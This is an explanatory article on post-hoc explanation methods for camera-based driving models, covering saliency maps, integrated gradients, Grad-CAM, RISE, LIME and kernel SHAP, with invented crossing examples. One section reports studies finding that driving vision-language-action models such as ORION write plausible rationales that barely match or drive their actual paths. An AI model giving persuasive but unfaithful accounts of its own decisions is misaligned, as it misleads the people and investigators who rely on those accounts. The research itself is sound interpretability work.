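# Saliency maps, LIME and object-level explanations for camera-based driving models

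## Driving models and what it means to explain one decision

A camera-based driving model is a neural network that turns images from a car's cameras into a steering angle, a braking command or a path for the next few seconds. In its basic form, it outputs no explanation for its decision. Researchers have built tools to identify afterwards which parts of the image mattered for a single decision. Saliency maps colour every pixel by its importance. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the driving model on altered copies of one image. Other methods give a single score to each object in the scene, such as a pedestrian or a traffic light.

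These tools are in demand partly because testing has limits. *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems* (Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues, 2021) points out that nobody can list and test every situation a car may meet. A good test record therefore does not show how the model will behave in other situations. A network trained on recordings of human drivers can also learn coincidences in those recordings. If vans often stood beside the crossings where drivers braked, the network might learn to brake for vans and still do well on test drives through the same streets.

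### Pipelines and end-to-end models

Early self-driving cars, such as Stanley, which completed a 142-mile desert race in 2005, and Boss, which won a race on an urban course two years later, ran on a pipeline of separate programs. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) describes how the work is usually divided into perception, planning and control. Perception turns raw sensor data into a description of obstacles, signs, lane markings and the car's own position. Planning predicts how other road users will move, then chooses a route, a manoeuvre and a collision-free path. Control follows that path using the steering, throttle and brakes.

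In a pipeline, engineers can trace a fault by checking what each module reported. If the car runs a red light that the perception module reported correctly, the fault lies in a later module. However, engineers must decide by hand what the modules pass to one another, and no one has shown that their choices are the best ones for driving. A small error in perception can also grow as planning and control build on it.

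An end-to-end driving model replaces most or all of this with a single neural network that maps sensor data directly to a driving action or a planned path, though control often stays separate. Dean Pomerleau designed an early example in 1988, and PilotNet, from 2016, is a much-studied later one. Many of these networks learn by imitation, which means that training adjusts the network until its output matches what human drivers did in the recordings. The output can be values for steering, throttle and brake, or a list of waypoints, which are the positions the car should reach at fixed moments in the near future. Some newer models score a large set of candidate paths and pick the best. The form of the output matters because most explanation methods need one number to explain, such as the steering angle or the score of one path.

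Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) note in *Driving the Wrong Way* that end-to-end models lack the clear interfaces that once let engineers test each module. Debugging then becomes a costly cycle of collecting new data and retraining, guided mainly by best guesses. When such a model runs a red light, it may contain no variable labelled "light: red" for engineers to check. Zablocki and colleagues add that when someone tries to explain the network from outside, it is often unclear whether the explanation concerns what the network perceived, how it weighed what it perceived, or the action it chose.

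A vision-language-action model adds a language model to the end-to-end design, so it can take instructions in words and can often write out a rationale for its path. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents these models as more interpretable, but the rationale is also an output of the network and needs checking like any other.

### A car brakes before a crossing

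One small scene illustrates most of the difficulties. A car brakes as it approaches a crossing where the traffic light is red, a pedestrian is on the crossing, and a van is parked at the kerb. Suppose the driving model gives a brake score between 0 (no braking) and 1 (full braking), which depends on the scene as follows.

| What the cameras show | Brake score |
|---|---|
| Red light and pedestrian | 0.9 |
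| Red light, no pedestrian | 0.8 |
| Pedestrian, no red light | 0.8 |
| Neither | 0 |

The van never changes the score, whether it is there or not. These numbers are invented and describe no real model.

Either the light or the pedestrian is enough to make this model brake, and the two together make it brake only slightly harder. The van has no effect, though it may well be the largest thing in the picture. Nobody has a table like this in advance for a real network, but here we know the right answer and can check any explanation of the braking against it.

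### Post-hoc, local, attribution

The driving model *f* takes a camera image *x* and outputs a brake score *f*(*x*). A post-hoc explanation is computed for a trained model that was not designed to be interpretable. It leaves *f* unchanged, so it does not affect driving performance. The alternative is to design the model from the start so that people can follow how it works.

A local explanation covers one decision on one input, such as why *f* gave 0.9 for this image, while a global explanation covers how *f* behaves in general. A local explanation of the braking at this crossing may not hold at the next crossing, or at the same one at night, which is easy to forget when a picture looks convincing. Usage varies a little. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) calls an explanation global when it covers the whole behaviour of the vehicle and local when it covers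 only part of it.

An attribution divides the input into parts and gives each part a score for how much it contributed to the output. If the parts are numbered 1 to *n*, the explanation is a list of scores *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ. In many methods, a positive score means that the part pushed the output up (towards braking, in the example) and a negative score means that it pushed the output down. Methods differ in what they mean by "contributed". Some measure how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in the part. Others hide the part and record how much the output changes. LIME fits a simple model and takes the scores from it. These quantities need not agree, and they can differ greatly in a scene where either of two causes would be enough to produce the output.

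The other choice is what to count as a part. The smallest part is a single pixel, and a saliency map shows the attribution for every pixel as a heat map over the image. At the crossing, it might show a blurred warm-coloured area over the pedestrian's upper body and part of the road behind, and the viewer has to decide what that area refers to. A superpixel is a larger part, a patch of neighbouring pixels of similar colour. An algorithm finds these patches without identifying what they show, so the pedestrian's coat may form one patch while the dark trousers merge with the shadow under the van.

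An object-level explanation treats each whole object as a unit. *Comprehensive Evaluation of End-to-End Driving Model Explanations for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues, 2024) gives each vehicle, lane, pedestrian or traffic light one score and colours its bounding box accordingly. At the crossing, this gives about three labelled numbers, which are far easier to read than a heat map. But a person or a detection program must find the objects first, and anything they leave out gets no score.

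A concept is a property that people can name, such as "red light" or "blocked lane", and that an analyst locates in the model's internal activity instead of in the image. Motzkus and Bernhard do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the driving model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. They then check each feature for a meaning that people would recognise. Concepts can capture information that no region of the image can. A box around the traffic light is in the same place whether the light is red or green, and a box around the van does not show whether it blocks the lane.

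### Fidelity and persuasibility

Larger units make explanations easier to read, but not necessarily truer. Zhang and colleagues raise this concern about object-level explanations, since the driving model computes on pixels and a list of objects might be easy to read without accurately describing that computation. They distinguish fidelity, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model actually used, from persuasibility, which is how well people understand an explanation and agree with it, whether or not it is true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, make the same distinction for language models, using the terms faithfulness and plausibility.

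A printout of every parameter in the network would have perfect fidelity but would persuade nobody, since nobody could read it. The opposite failure, an explanation that is persuasive but not faithful, is harder to notice. ORION, a vision-language-action model, writes a description of the scene, a list of important objects and a driving decision before it plans a path. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran ORION in the driving simulator CARLA and compared the intention stated in the text (speed up, hold speed, slow down) with what the car did. The two agreed in 74 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the scene and the distance, the best result of the three models tested. Someone comparing the text with the car's speed would have found little reason to doubt the explanation.

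Then they took one passage that ORION had written while braking and fed it back in at every step of a drive along an empty road. The distance that ORION planned to cover in the next three seconds shrank in 81.9 per cent of steps, by 0.44 metres on average, so the text did influence the path. When they shuffled the passage's words into nonsense, the distance shrank in 81.4 per cent of steps, by 0.43 metres. Text consisting only of the word "depicts", repeated, had nearly twice the effect of the original, so the text's influence on the path did not come from its meaning.

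Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, found much the same on recordings of real streets. When they rewrote ORION's stated decision into a different one, the path moved no more than after a harmless paraphrase. Deleting the text altogether moved the path 0.18 metres more than a paraphrase did, on average over its waypoints. Blanking the cameras moved it 2.41 metres. Their results are not perfectly clean, since a stock sentence that negated the decision did shift the path by 0.11 metres beyond the paraphrase. Still, that is under a twentieth of what the cameras contributed. ORION's rationale has a good deal of persuasibility and very little fidelity. (Its persuasibility has limits too: in simulated scenes with pedestrians, 60 to 72 per cent of its texts mentioned things that were not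 there, and a passenger looking out of the window might notice.)

A model's text can also influence its driving without matching it. Both studies found that the meaning of the text affects the path planned by Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5. A false mention of a pedestrian on an empty road shortened the path, and an instruction to accelerate lengthened it. But Manalu and colleagues found that when the text announced a move to the left or right, the planned path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, slightly less often than expected by chance. The check is crude, because a bend in the road can hide a small move within the lane. Still, a passenger who compared the announcements with the car's movement would have little reason to believe them.

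Asking people which explanation they prefer measures only how persuasive the explanations are. A developer who optimises for this preference when choosing an explanation method will get explanations that people like, but they may describe the model less accurately.

### Who wants explanations, and for what

Passengers want to know whether the car has interpreted the situation correctly and, in cars where a person may have to take over, whether that is necessary now. They have a few seconds to take in an explanation and no technical training. The explanation should help them trust the car as much as its abilities justify, since too much trust is as dangerous as too little. At the crossing, "braking for the red light" would probably satisfy most passengers, even though the car would have stopped for the pedestrian without the red light.

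Engineers look for faults, so they want to know whether the model makes the right decision for the wrong reasons and where it will fail next. For them the important fact about the crossing might be the van's score, because any score other than zero would mean the training data needed attention. They need an explanation to be faithful, even if it is ugly, because an unfaithful one leads them to fix something that wasn't broken.

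Accident investigators start from a single event and work backwards. Omeiza and colleagues illustrate this with the "Molly problem", devised by the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. A self-driving car with nobody inside hits a young girl called Molly as she crosses the road alone, with no witnesses. The few clues available would include what the car observed and which rules and signs it acted on. Investigators have time and expertise, so they can use a long, detailed explanation. They also ask questions that a heat map is poorly suited to answering, such as whether the car would have braked if the light had been green. In the invented scene, it would have braked, with a score of 0.8.

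Approval authorities decide whether a vehicle may go on the road, so they need assurance about its general behaviour. A local explanation gives them one data point. Many such explanations from well-chosen situations might support a broader judgement, if each is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that where an explanation carries legal consequences, a convincing one that misrepresents the model may be the worst outcome. This applies to both authorities and investigators, because they act on the explanation and cannot easily see when it is wrong.

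## How saliency maps score the pixels of a road scene

Saliency maps for driving models began largely as a debugging tool. When the chip maker NVIDIA was road-testing its steering network PilotNet, its engineers wanted to check, while the car was moving, which parts of the camera image the steering depended on. Bojarski, Firner and colleagues described a method fast enough for this in *VisualBackProp* (2016), and Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues applied it to PilotNet in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017).

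### PilotNet and VisualBackProp

PilotNet is a convolutional network with five convolutional layers. Each of these layers slides small filters over its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. The grid of responses from one filter is called a feature map. Deeper layers apply their filters to the previous layer's feature maps, so they respond to larger and more complex patterns, but on a coarser grid. Three fully connected layers then turn the last feature maps into a single number, 1/*r*, where *r* is the car's turning radius.

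VisualBackProp assumes that deeper layers contain less information irrelevant to the output. If so, the deep maps mark the right places but are blurred, while the shallow maps are sharp but cluttered. The method combines the two.

1. Average the feature maps of each layer, which leaves one map per layer.
2. Scale the deepest map up to the size of the map in the layer below.
3. Multiply the two maps, cell by cell.
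4. Scale the product up again, multiply it by the next map down, and repeat until the result has the size of the image.
5. Rescale the result to run from 0 to 1.

A pixel stays bright only if its location was active in every layer. Any sharp edge activates the first layer, but if the deeper layers hardly respond to it, the multiplication removes it. One PilotNet map highlighted the lane lines and the bases of cars but not a nearly horizontal crosswalk line. On a street without markings, the map highlighted the parked cars. The map also marked a half-hidden construction vehicle, although the team believed the training data contained no such vehicle.

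The 2016 paper shows how engineers can use such maps to look for faults. Bojarski and colleagues trained two steering networks on recordings from a public driving dataset and drew the map for the same image at several points in training. The lane markings gradually emerged in the map as training progressed. In one sharp turn, a network's steering-wheel angle differed from the human driver's by about 21 degrees, and the map highlighted poor visual cues.

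However, none of the five steps uses the steering angle. The fully connected layers determine whether an edge on the left makes the car turn left or right, and VisualBackProp ignores them. An engineer could fill those layers with random numbers and get exactly the same map. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) objects that, for this reason, the map may not show what contributed to the output.

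The theory behind the method has the same limit, because it defines a pixel's contribution to the last convolutional layer. Signals travel from a pixel to that layer along many paths of connections. If *w* is the weight of a connection, *a* the activity of the neuron it leads to and *b* that neuron's bias (a fixed offset), the definition and the quantity that VisualBackProp computes are:

contribution = pixel value × Σ over paths of Π *w* · *a*/(*a* + *b*)

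VisualBackProp = constant × pixel value × Σ over paths of Π *a*

The second formula leaves out the weights. Bojarski and colleagues argue that this matters little when the filters are small, since few paths then start from each pixel. But a weight can be negative even when there are few paths, and without its sign, a connection that suppresses a response looks like one that supports it. The main evidence for PilotNet's maps is therefore a separate experiment, in which the team shifted the marked regions and measured the change in steering.

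Other groups soon adapted the method. *Deep Steering* (2017) adds each layer's average map back to the product, so a location can stay visible even if the deeper layers were inactive there. Its maps highlighted lane markings and nearby vehicles, and in one scene the outline of a valley.

### The plain gradient and saturation

Most other saliency methods come from image classification and start from the output. The simplest scores each pixel by the gradient,

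*a*ᵢ = ∂*f*(*x*)/∂*x*ᵢ,

which is the rate at which the output *f* changes as pixel value *x*ᵢ changes. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives this rate for every pixel in a single pass backwards through the network. As Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* explains, a positive score means that a slightly higher pixel value would raise the output, and a negative score that it would lower it. Many maps show only the size of the gradient and drop the sign.

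Gradients vary a lot between neighbouring pixels and between nearly identical images, so the raw map often looks like scattered dots. A common remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the maps from about 50 copies of the image, each with different random noise added.

Averaging over small amounts of noise does not reliably fix saturation. Suppose a model measures the redness *r* of a traffic light on a scale from 0 to 1 and computes the brake score min(1, 2*r*). The score rises from 0 to 1 as *r* increases from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 1. At *r* = 0.8, the car brakes fully. Making the light slightly redder or paler does not change the score, so the gradient is 0. The map leaves the traffic light blank, although the light is the only thing that makes this car brake.

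Driving researchers were slow to take up gradient maps. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) found no notable use of them in end-to-end driving, although they were popular in other fields and did not require much computation.

### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deal with saturation by collecting gradients along a whole path. They choose a baseline *x*′, an image that represents the absence of a signal, and move in a straight line from it to the real image *x*. The score of a pixel is its total change multiplied by the average gradient along the way:

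*a*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ d*α*

With a baseline of *r* = 0 for the traffic light, the gradient is 2 until *r* reaches 0.5, which is 62.5 per cent of the way to 0.8, and 0 after that. The average gradient is 0.625 × 2 = 1.25, and multiplying it by the distance of 0.8 gives a score of 1.0, which now attributes all of the braking to the light. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points, and with 20 points the score is 0.96.

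The result is 1.0 because integrated gradients always add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), a property called completeness. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) points out that a reader can therefore treat each score as a share of the change in output, which is not possible with plain gradients.

Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the inputs. For example, if the output is the smaller of two inputs, one rising from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to the first. Shapley values, a rival method from economics, give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. The straight line that integrated gradients follow from the starting inputs to the final ones is also a choice. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) replaces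 it with a different path, which preserves completeness but may give unequal scores to two inputs that play the same role.

The baseline matters even more for a driving model. A black image contains no object, so an object-recognition network usually scores it near zero, which makes it a natural baseline. To a driving model, the same image resembles an unlit road or a covered camera, and the model still outputs some steering angle. If it steers 2 degrees left on the black image and 5 degrees left on the real one, the map divides only the 3-degree difference among the pixels, not the full 5 degrees.

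A black baseline also makes the factor (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) close to zero for every dark pixel, so a dark pixel gets almost no score however much the model relies on it. Zhu, Wulff and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction*, consider this a fatal flaw for driving because black cars and black clothing are common. Similarly, a red light has high red values and near-zero green values, so the map can score the presence of red but hardly ever the absence of green.

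A grey baseline moves the blind spot to grey objects, including much of the road surface. Engineers can also average over several baselines, or use an image of the same crossing with a green light as the baseline. Only the pixels of the traffic light then differ between the two images, so only they can receive a score. These scores explain only why the car brakes here when it would not have braked at green.

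### Grad-CAM and random masking

Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, follow the gradient back only as far as the last convolutional layer. For each feature map *A*ₖ in that layer, they average the gradient of the output over all cells of the map, which gives the map a weight *w*ₖ. They then add up the weighted maps and discard negative values:

map = max(0, Σₖ *w*ₖ*A*ₖ), with *w*ₖ = the average of ∂*f*/∂*A*ₖ over all cells

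VisualBackProp gives every feature map in a layer the same weight, while Grad-CAM weights each one by its effect on the output. Grad-CAM's map is therefore specific to the model's decision, but it has the coarse resolution of the last convolutional layer, and scaling it up to the size of the image produces blurry blobs. At a crossing, one blob may cover both a pedestrian and the bonnet of the car behind. Guided Grad-CAM sharpens the map by multiplying it by a finer pixel map.

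RISE needs no gradients at all. Petsiuk and colleagues (2018), in *RISE*, estimate importance by hiding random parts of the image many times over. They draw a small random grid of kept and dropped cells, enlarge it to the size of the image so that its edges become soft, and shift it slightly. Multiplying the image by this mask *M* darkens the dropped regions, and the model then computes its output for the darkened image. Over many masks, the score of pixel *i* is

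*a*ᵢ = E[*f*(*x* ⊙ *M*) · *M*ᵢ] / E[*M*ᵢ],

where E is the average over masks and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that, apart from the soft edges, this is simply the average output over the masked images in which pixel *i* stayed visible. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanation methods for object detection, counts two things in its favour: it works on any vision model without access to the inside, and its soft masks give smooth maps.

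These definitions produce very different numbers. In the invented crossing used earlier, a red light or a pedestrian alone gives a brake score of 0.8, both together give 0.9, and a parked van has no effect. To compute gradients, we let *l* and *p* stand for the visibility of the red light and the pedestrian, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully visible). The formula 0.8*l* + 0.8*p* − 0.7*lp* reproduces all four scores. The RISE calculation here assumes that each mask hides each object with a probability of one half, and that a hidden object affects the model exactly as an absent one would.

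| Method | Red light | Pedestrian | Van |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from the empty scene | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| RISE | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.625 |

Every row is correct by its own definition. The gradient is small because weakening one cause changes little when both are present. Integrated gradients divide the full score of 0.9 equally between the two causes. Hiding the van makes no difference to the brake score, so RISE gives it the average score over all masked images, 0.625. A reader who expects objects with no effect to score zero in a RISE map would therefore think the van influenced the brake score.

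### When the output is a steering angle or a path

A classifier outputs one score per class, and a saliency map explains the score of a chosen class. A positive value counts as evidence for that class. A steering model has a single output and no classes, so the map explains that output, and the signs have a different meaning.

Suppose a model outputs 1/*r* as PilotNet does, with right turns positive and left turns negative. A positive attribution then means that a pixel pushed the steering to the right, and a negative one that it pushed to the left. Neither sign means that the pixel counted for or against the decision. On a straight road, the left lane line might push strongly to the right and the right line equally strongly to the left. The two contributions cancel, so the output is 0 and the car drives straight, even though both lines matter a lot.

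Grad-CAM's last step discards negative values. This makes sense for a class, where they mark evidence for something else, but with this steering output it deletes everything that pushed the car to the left. In a left turn, the map would show only what worked against the turn. To avoid this, an engineer can flip the sign of the output for left turns or draw one map for each direction.

The units also differ between methods. A plain gradient has units of output per unit of pixel brightness, while integrated gradients have the units of the output itself. If the output is in degrees, so are the integrated gradients scores, and they can be added up over a region. VisualBackProp and Grad-CAM maps are usually rescaled to the range from 0 to 1, after which they have neither sign nor units. Brightness in such a map is relative to the rest of the same image, so a sharp swerve and a tiny correction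 may produce equally bright spots.

A planned path is harder to explain, because its many numbers must be reduced to one before computing a gradient. That number could be the sideways position of the last waypoint, to explain a lane change, or the distance covered after three seconds, to explain braking. For distance, integrated gradients would be in metres, and a total of −4 on a pedestrian's pixels would mean that the pedestrian shortened the path by 4 metres compared with the baseline.

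Adding up all the coordinates is unwise because sideways and forward movements would mix and could cancel. Integrated gradients make the effect of the choice transparent because they are linear, so the map for a weighted sum of waypoints equals the same weighted sum of the maps for the individual waypoints. Readers need to know which number the engineer picked, because a map for "how far" and a map for "how far left" can mark different objects in the same scene.

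### Attention weights and SNNA

Many newer driving models use transformers, which cut the image into square patches and represent each patch by a vector called a token. An attention layer updates each token with information from the others. The network computes a weight *A*ᵢⱼ for each pair of tokens, and the new content of token *i* is Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ, where the value vector *v*ⱼ holds the information that token *j* contributes. Plotting these weights over the patches produces an image that looks just like a saliency map, and it requires no extra computation because the model computes the weights anyway.

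An attention weight is an intermediate step in the calculation and, unlike an attribution, does not measure an effect on the output. Zhu and colleagues stress that the weight ignores the size of the value vector *v*ⱼ that it multiplies. If one patch has a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.1, it contributes a vector of length 0.06. Another with a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.4, although it looks three times fainter on the map. The weights are also not specific to an action, so the same map would have to explain both "slow down" and "turn left". Information can also bypass attention through skip connections, which carry each token past the layer unchanged.

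Tampuu and colleagues describe a different kind of attention in some convolutional driving models, which predict a mask of weights over the image and multiply their feature maps by it. A weight of zero removes the features at that location from all later computation, but a high weight doesn't guarantee that later layers use them.

Smooth Noise Norm Attention (SNNA), the method of Zhu and colleagues, computes an attribution from a transformer's attention to explain the model's score for one action. They trained the transformer to score four actions (move forward, slow down, turn left, turn right), several of which may be possible in the same scene. They trained it first on unlabelled road images and then on BDD-OIA, a set of about 22,000 complicated street scenes that people had labelled with the possible actions.

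1. In each layer, multiply every attention weight by the length of the value vector it applies to.
2. Multiply the result by the gradient of the action's score with respect to that attention weight, discard negative products, and average over the layer's parallel sets of weights.
3. Add 1 to each token's weight on itself, to account for the skip connection.
4. Multiply the resulting matrices of all layers together.
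5. Multiply the result, entry by entry, by the gradient at the last layer's attention weights, averaged over five copies of the image with random noise added.
6. Take the scores for the token from which the model computes its actions, arrange them by patch, and scale them up to the size of the image.

The gradient in the second step makes the map specific to one action, but discarding negative products hides evidence against that action. A red light that lowers the score for "move forward" should largely disappear from that action's map, so an engineer would have to draw the map for "slow down" to look for it.

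The averaging makes the maps look cleaner by removing scattered highlights, which Zhu and colleagues regard as noise unrelated to the decision. They acknowledge, though, that no ground truth shows which pixels are noise, so the averaging might remove a faint spot that the model used.

### Seven cameras and a planned path

In the most recent example, *TuringPAI*, the Foundation Model Team at the Chinese carmaker XPeng (2026) applied integrated gradients to a vision-language-action model meant for production cars. The model takes four consecutive frames from seven cameras and plans the next six seconds as 72 waypoints. The team had also built a version that passes far fewer image tokens to the language model. To check whether it still relied on the same visual cues as the full version, they compared the two versions' saliency maps for the planned path side by side.

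In a left turn by day, the saliency maps for both the full and compressed versions highlighted the car ahead, a cyclist on the right and a pedestrian near the crossing. In a left turn at night, both highlighted the traffic signal and the rear wheel or tail lights of the SUV in front. The compressed version's maps tended to be more concentrated, with less highlighting on the sky, buildings and vegetation, though this varied between cameras. In one fisheye view, its map also highlighted a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user who was less apparent in the full version's map. The team presents this as a qualitative comparison of the cases it examined, including five other scenes, such as a car cutting in and dense traffic on a bridge.

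The paper does not state which baseline the team used, how many steps it took along the path, or which single number it computed from the 72 waypoints. The baseline matters for the night scene, where the team reports weaker responses in the darker surroundings, because a black baseline would give dark pixels low scores however the model used them. Without knowing what that number measured, readers cannot tell whether a marked cyclist slowed the car or moved its path sideways.

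The display also covers only the seven images from the last moment, out of the 28 the model received. If the car ahead mattered because it was slowing down, some of the evidence lies in the earlier frames. Still, the maps are better suited to comparing the two versions than to investigating an accident. If both versions use the same settings, a large shift in the marked objects would be a reason to look closer, even if no single map is right.

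### Computing cost

| Method | Work for one map |
|---|---|
| VisualBackProp | Less than one forward pass, after the pass that produced the steering angle |
| Plain gradient | One forward and one backward pass |
| Grad-CAM | One forward pass, and a backward pass to the last convolutional layer |
| SNNA | Gradients for the image and five noisy copies |
| SmoothGrad | About 50 plain gradients |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 plain gradients |
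| RISE | One forward pass for each of a large number of masks |

In the 2016 tests, VisualBackProp took 2.0 milliseconds per map on a laptop graphics chip. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes shares of the output back from layer to layer, took 24.6 milliseconds and produced similar maps. NVIDIA could therefore run VisualBackProp on the test car's computer and show the maps on a screen by the driver.

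Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps of integrated gradients usually bring the sum of the scores within 5 per cent of the correct total, though a highly nonlinear translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Completeness means that the correct total is *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), so an engineer can add up the scores and take more steps if the sum is too far off.

Methods that need many passes are slow on a large model. The vision and language parts of XPeng's model take about 70 milliseconds per forward pass on the car's chip, which must produce a new path every 83 milliseconds. Run one after another, the forward passes for 20 steps of integrated gradients would take at least 1.4 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 19 metres. RISE with 1,000 masks would take at least 70 seconds. Engineers and investigators can wait that long for a recorded scene, but a display for passengers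 would have to use one of the methods that need less computation. The method that needs the least does not take the car's decision into account.

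## How LIME fits a local model to a road scene

LIME, like RISE, hides random parts of an image and records the model's output each time. RISE averages those outputs, while LIME fits a simple formula to them and uses it to get its scores. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME as a method for any classifier or regressor. It therefore needs no access to a driving model's weights or gradients, only the ability to run the model on altered images.

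*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes LIME's default settings. An engineer using them would explain a brake score as follows.

1. Cut the image into superpixels, often 60 to 100 of them.
2. Toss a coin for each superpixel and paint over those that come up tails with their own average colour.
3. Run the driving model on the altered image and record the brake score.
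4. Repeat the second and third steps until there are 1,000 altered images.
5. Give each altered image a weight, which is larger if less of the image is hidden.
6. Fit a linear formula that predicts the brake score from which superpixels are visible.
7. Highlight the superpixels with the largest positive coefficients, usually five.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether such pictures help people spot a bad model. They trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to recognise snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, of whom 10 trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's pictures, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. LIME could reveal the same kind of fault in a network that brakes for parked vans.

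### The objective and the kernel

Let *z* be the list of switches for one altered image, with *z*ⱼ = 1 if superpixel *j* is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and let *f*(*z*) be the model's output for that image. LIME looks for the local surrogate *g* that minimises

Σ over altered images of π(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*), with *g*(*z*) = *b* + Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*z*ⱼ

The coefficients *w*ⱼ are the scores, and *b* is the intercept, the surrogate's prediction when every superpixel is hidden. The term Ω penalises complicated surrogates. In the original version, it forbids more than *K* non-zero coefficients. A procedure called Lasso picks the *K* superpixels, and least squares then sets their coefficients. By default, the software uses ridge regression instead, which keeps every superpixel and shrinks the coefficients slightly.

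The kernel π sets the weight of each altered image. If *t* is the share of superpixels that are hidden, the default is

π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − *t*))² / (2*ν*²)), with width *ν* = 0.25

An image with a tenth of its superpixels hidden gets a weight of 0.98, one with half hidden gets 0.50, and one with nine tenths hidden gets 0.02. The kernel bases the weight only on how many superpixels are hidden, so hiding a superpixel that shows a pedestrian lowers the weight as much as hiding one that shows sky.

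*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) points out that LIME is a two-stage method, because it first approximates the model with a linear formula and then interprets that formula. If the formula fits badly, its coefficients do not describe the driving model.

### Either cue is enough

For example, suppose the red light and the pedestrian in the invented crossing each form one superpixel, and all four combinations of visible and hidden get equal weight. Each cue's coefficient is then the average brake score with the cue visible minus the average with it hidden. This is 0.85 − 0.40 = 0.45 for both the light and the pedestrian, and the intercept is 0.175.

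For comparison, the table adds a second invented model, which brakes hard only when both cues are present.

| Visible | First model | Linear fit | Second model | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light and pedestrian | 0.9 | 1.075 | 0.9 | 0.725 |
| Light only | 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.1 | 0.275 |
| Pedestrian only | 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.1 | 0.275 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.175 | 0 | −0.175 |

Both fits miss every true score by 0.175, and the first predicts more than full braking. More seriously, both give each cue a coefficient of 0.45, so LIME would highlight the same two patches equally strongly for both cars, even though the first would stop for a pedestrian at a green light and the second would barely slow down. Only the intercepts differ (0.175 and −0.175), and the usual LIME image doesn't show them.

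A linear formula adds up separate contributions, so it cannot represent "either is enough" or "only both together". Ribeiro and colleagues warn that there may be no faithful explanation if the model is strongly non-linear near the image. They suggest measuring the fit and showing the result to the user. This would help only partly here, because the linear formula accounts for 77 per cent of the variation in both models' scores, which looks like a reasonably good fit.

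The same thing happens with real networks. In *LIMEtree*, Sokol and Flach (2020) examined a photograph that a network classified as an Eskimo dog with 83 per cent probability. LIME gave the two most important patches scores of about 0.4 and 0.3. With only the first patch visible, the probability was already 77 per cent. Uncovering the second, which mattered mainly when the first was hidden, raised it to 81 per cent.

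Sokol and Flach replace the linear formula with a regression tree, which splits the altered images by whether a given patch is visible. A tree that splits on the light and then on the pedestrian reproduces all four brake scores exactly, for either model. With dozens of interacting patches, though, the tree may become too large to read.

### How kernel SHAP differs

Kernel SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, also fits a weighted linear formula to images with hidden parts. It chooses the weights so that the coefficients are Shapley values. These come from game theory and divide a total among players according to what each adds, averaged over every order in which the players could join. Here the players are the parts of the image. With *k* parts, of which *s* are visible, the weight is

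π = (*k* − 1) / [C(*k*, *s*) · *s* · (*k* − *s*)],

where C(*k*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* parts out of *k*. The weight is infinite when everything or nothing is visible, so the formula must match the model exactly in those two cases. LIME's kernel gives the most weight to lightly altered images, while this one also favours images in which almost everything is hidden.

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) lists four conditions that only Shapley values satisfy together. One is that a part that never changes the output scores zero. Another is that the scores add up to the whole change in output, like the completeness property of integrated gradients. LIME's scores don't have to add up this way. If a light, a pedestrian and a stopped car would each be enough for full braking, kernel SHAP gives each a score of one third, while LIME with equal sample weights gives each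 a quarter and has an intercept of 0.5.

With the light and the pedestrian as the only features, kernel SHAP also gives each a score of 0.45, but with an intercept of zero. It matches the output for the real scene and the empty one exactly, and predicts 0.45 for a single cue, where the first model gives 0.8 and the second 0.1. The two models now have identical scores and intercepts, so their explanations are indistinguishable.

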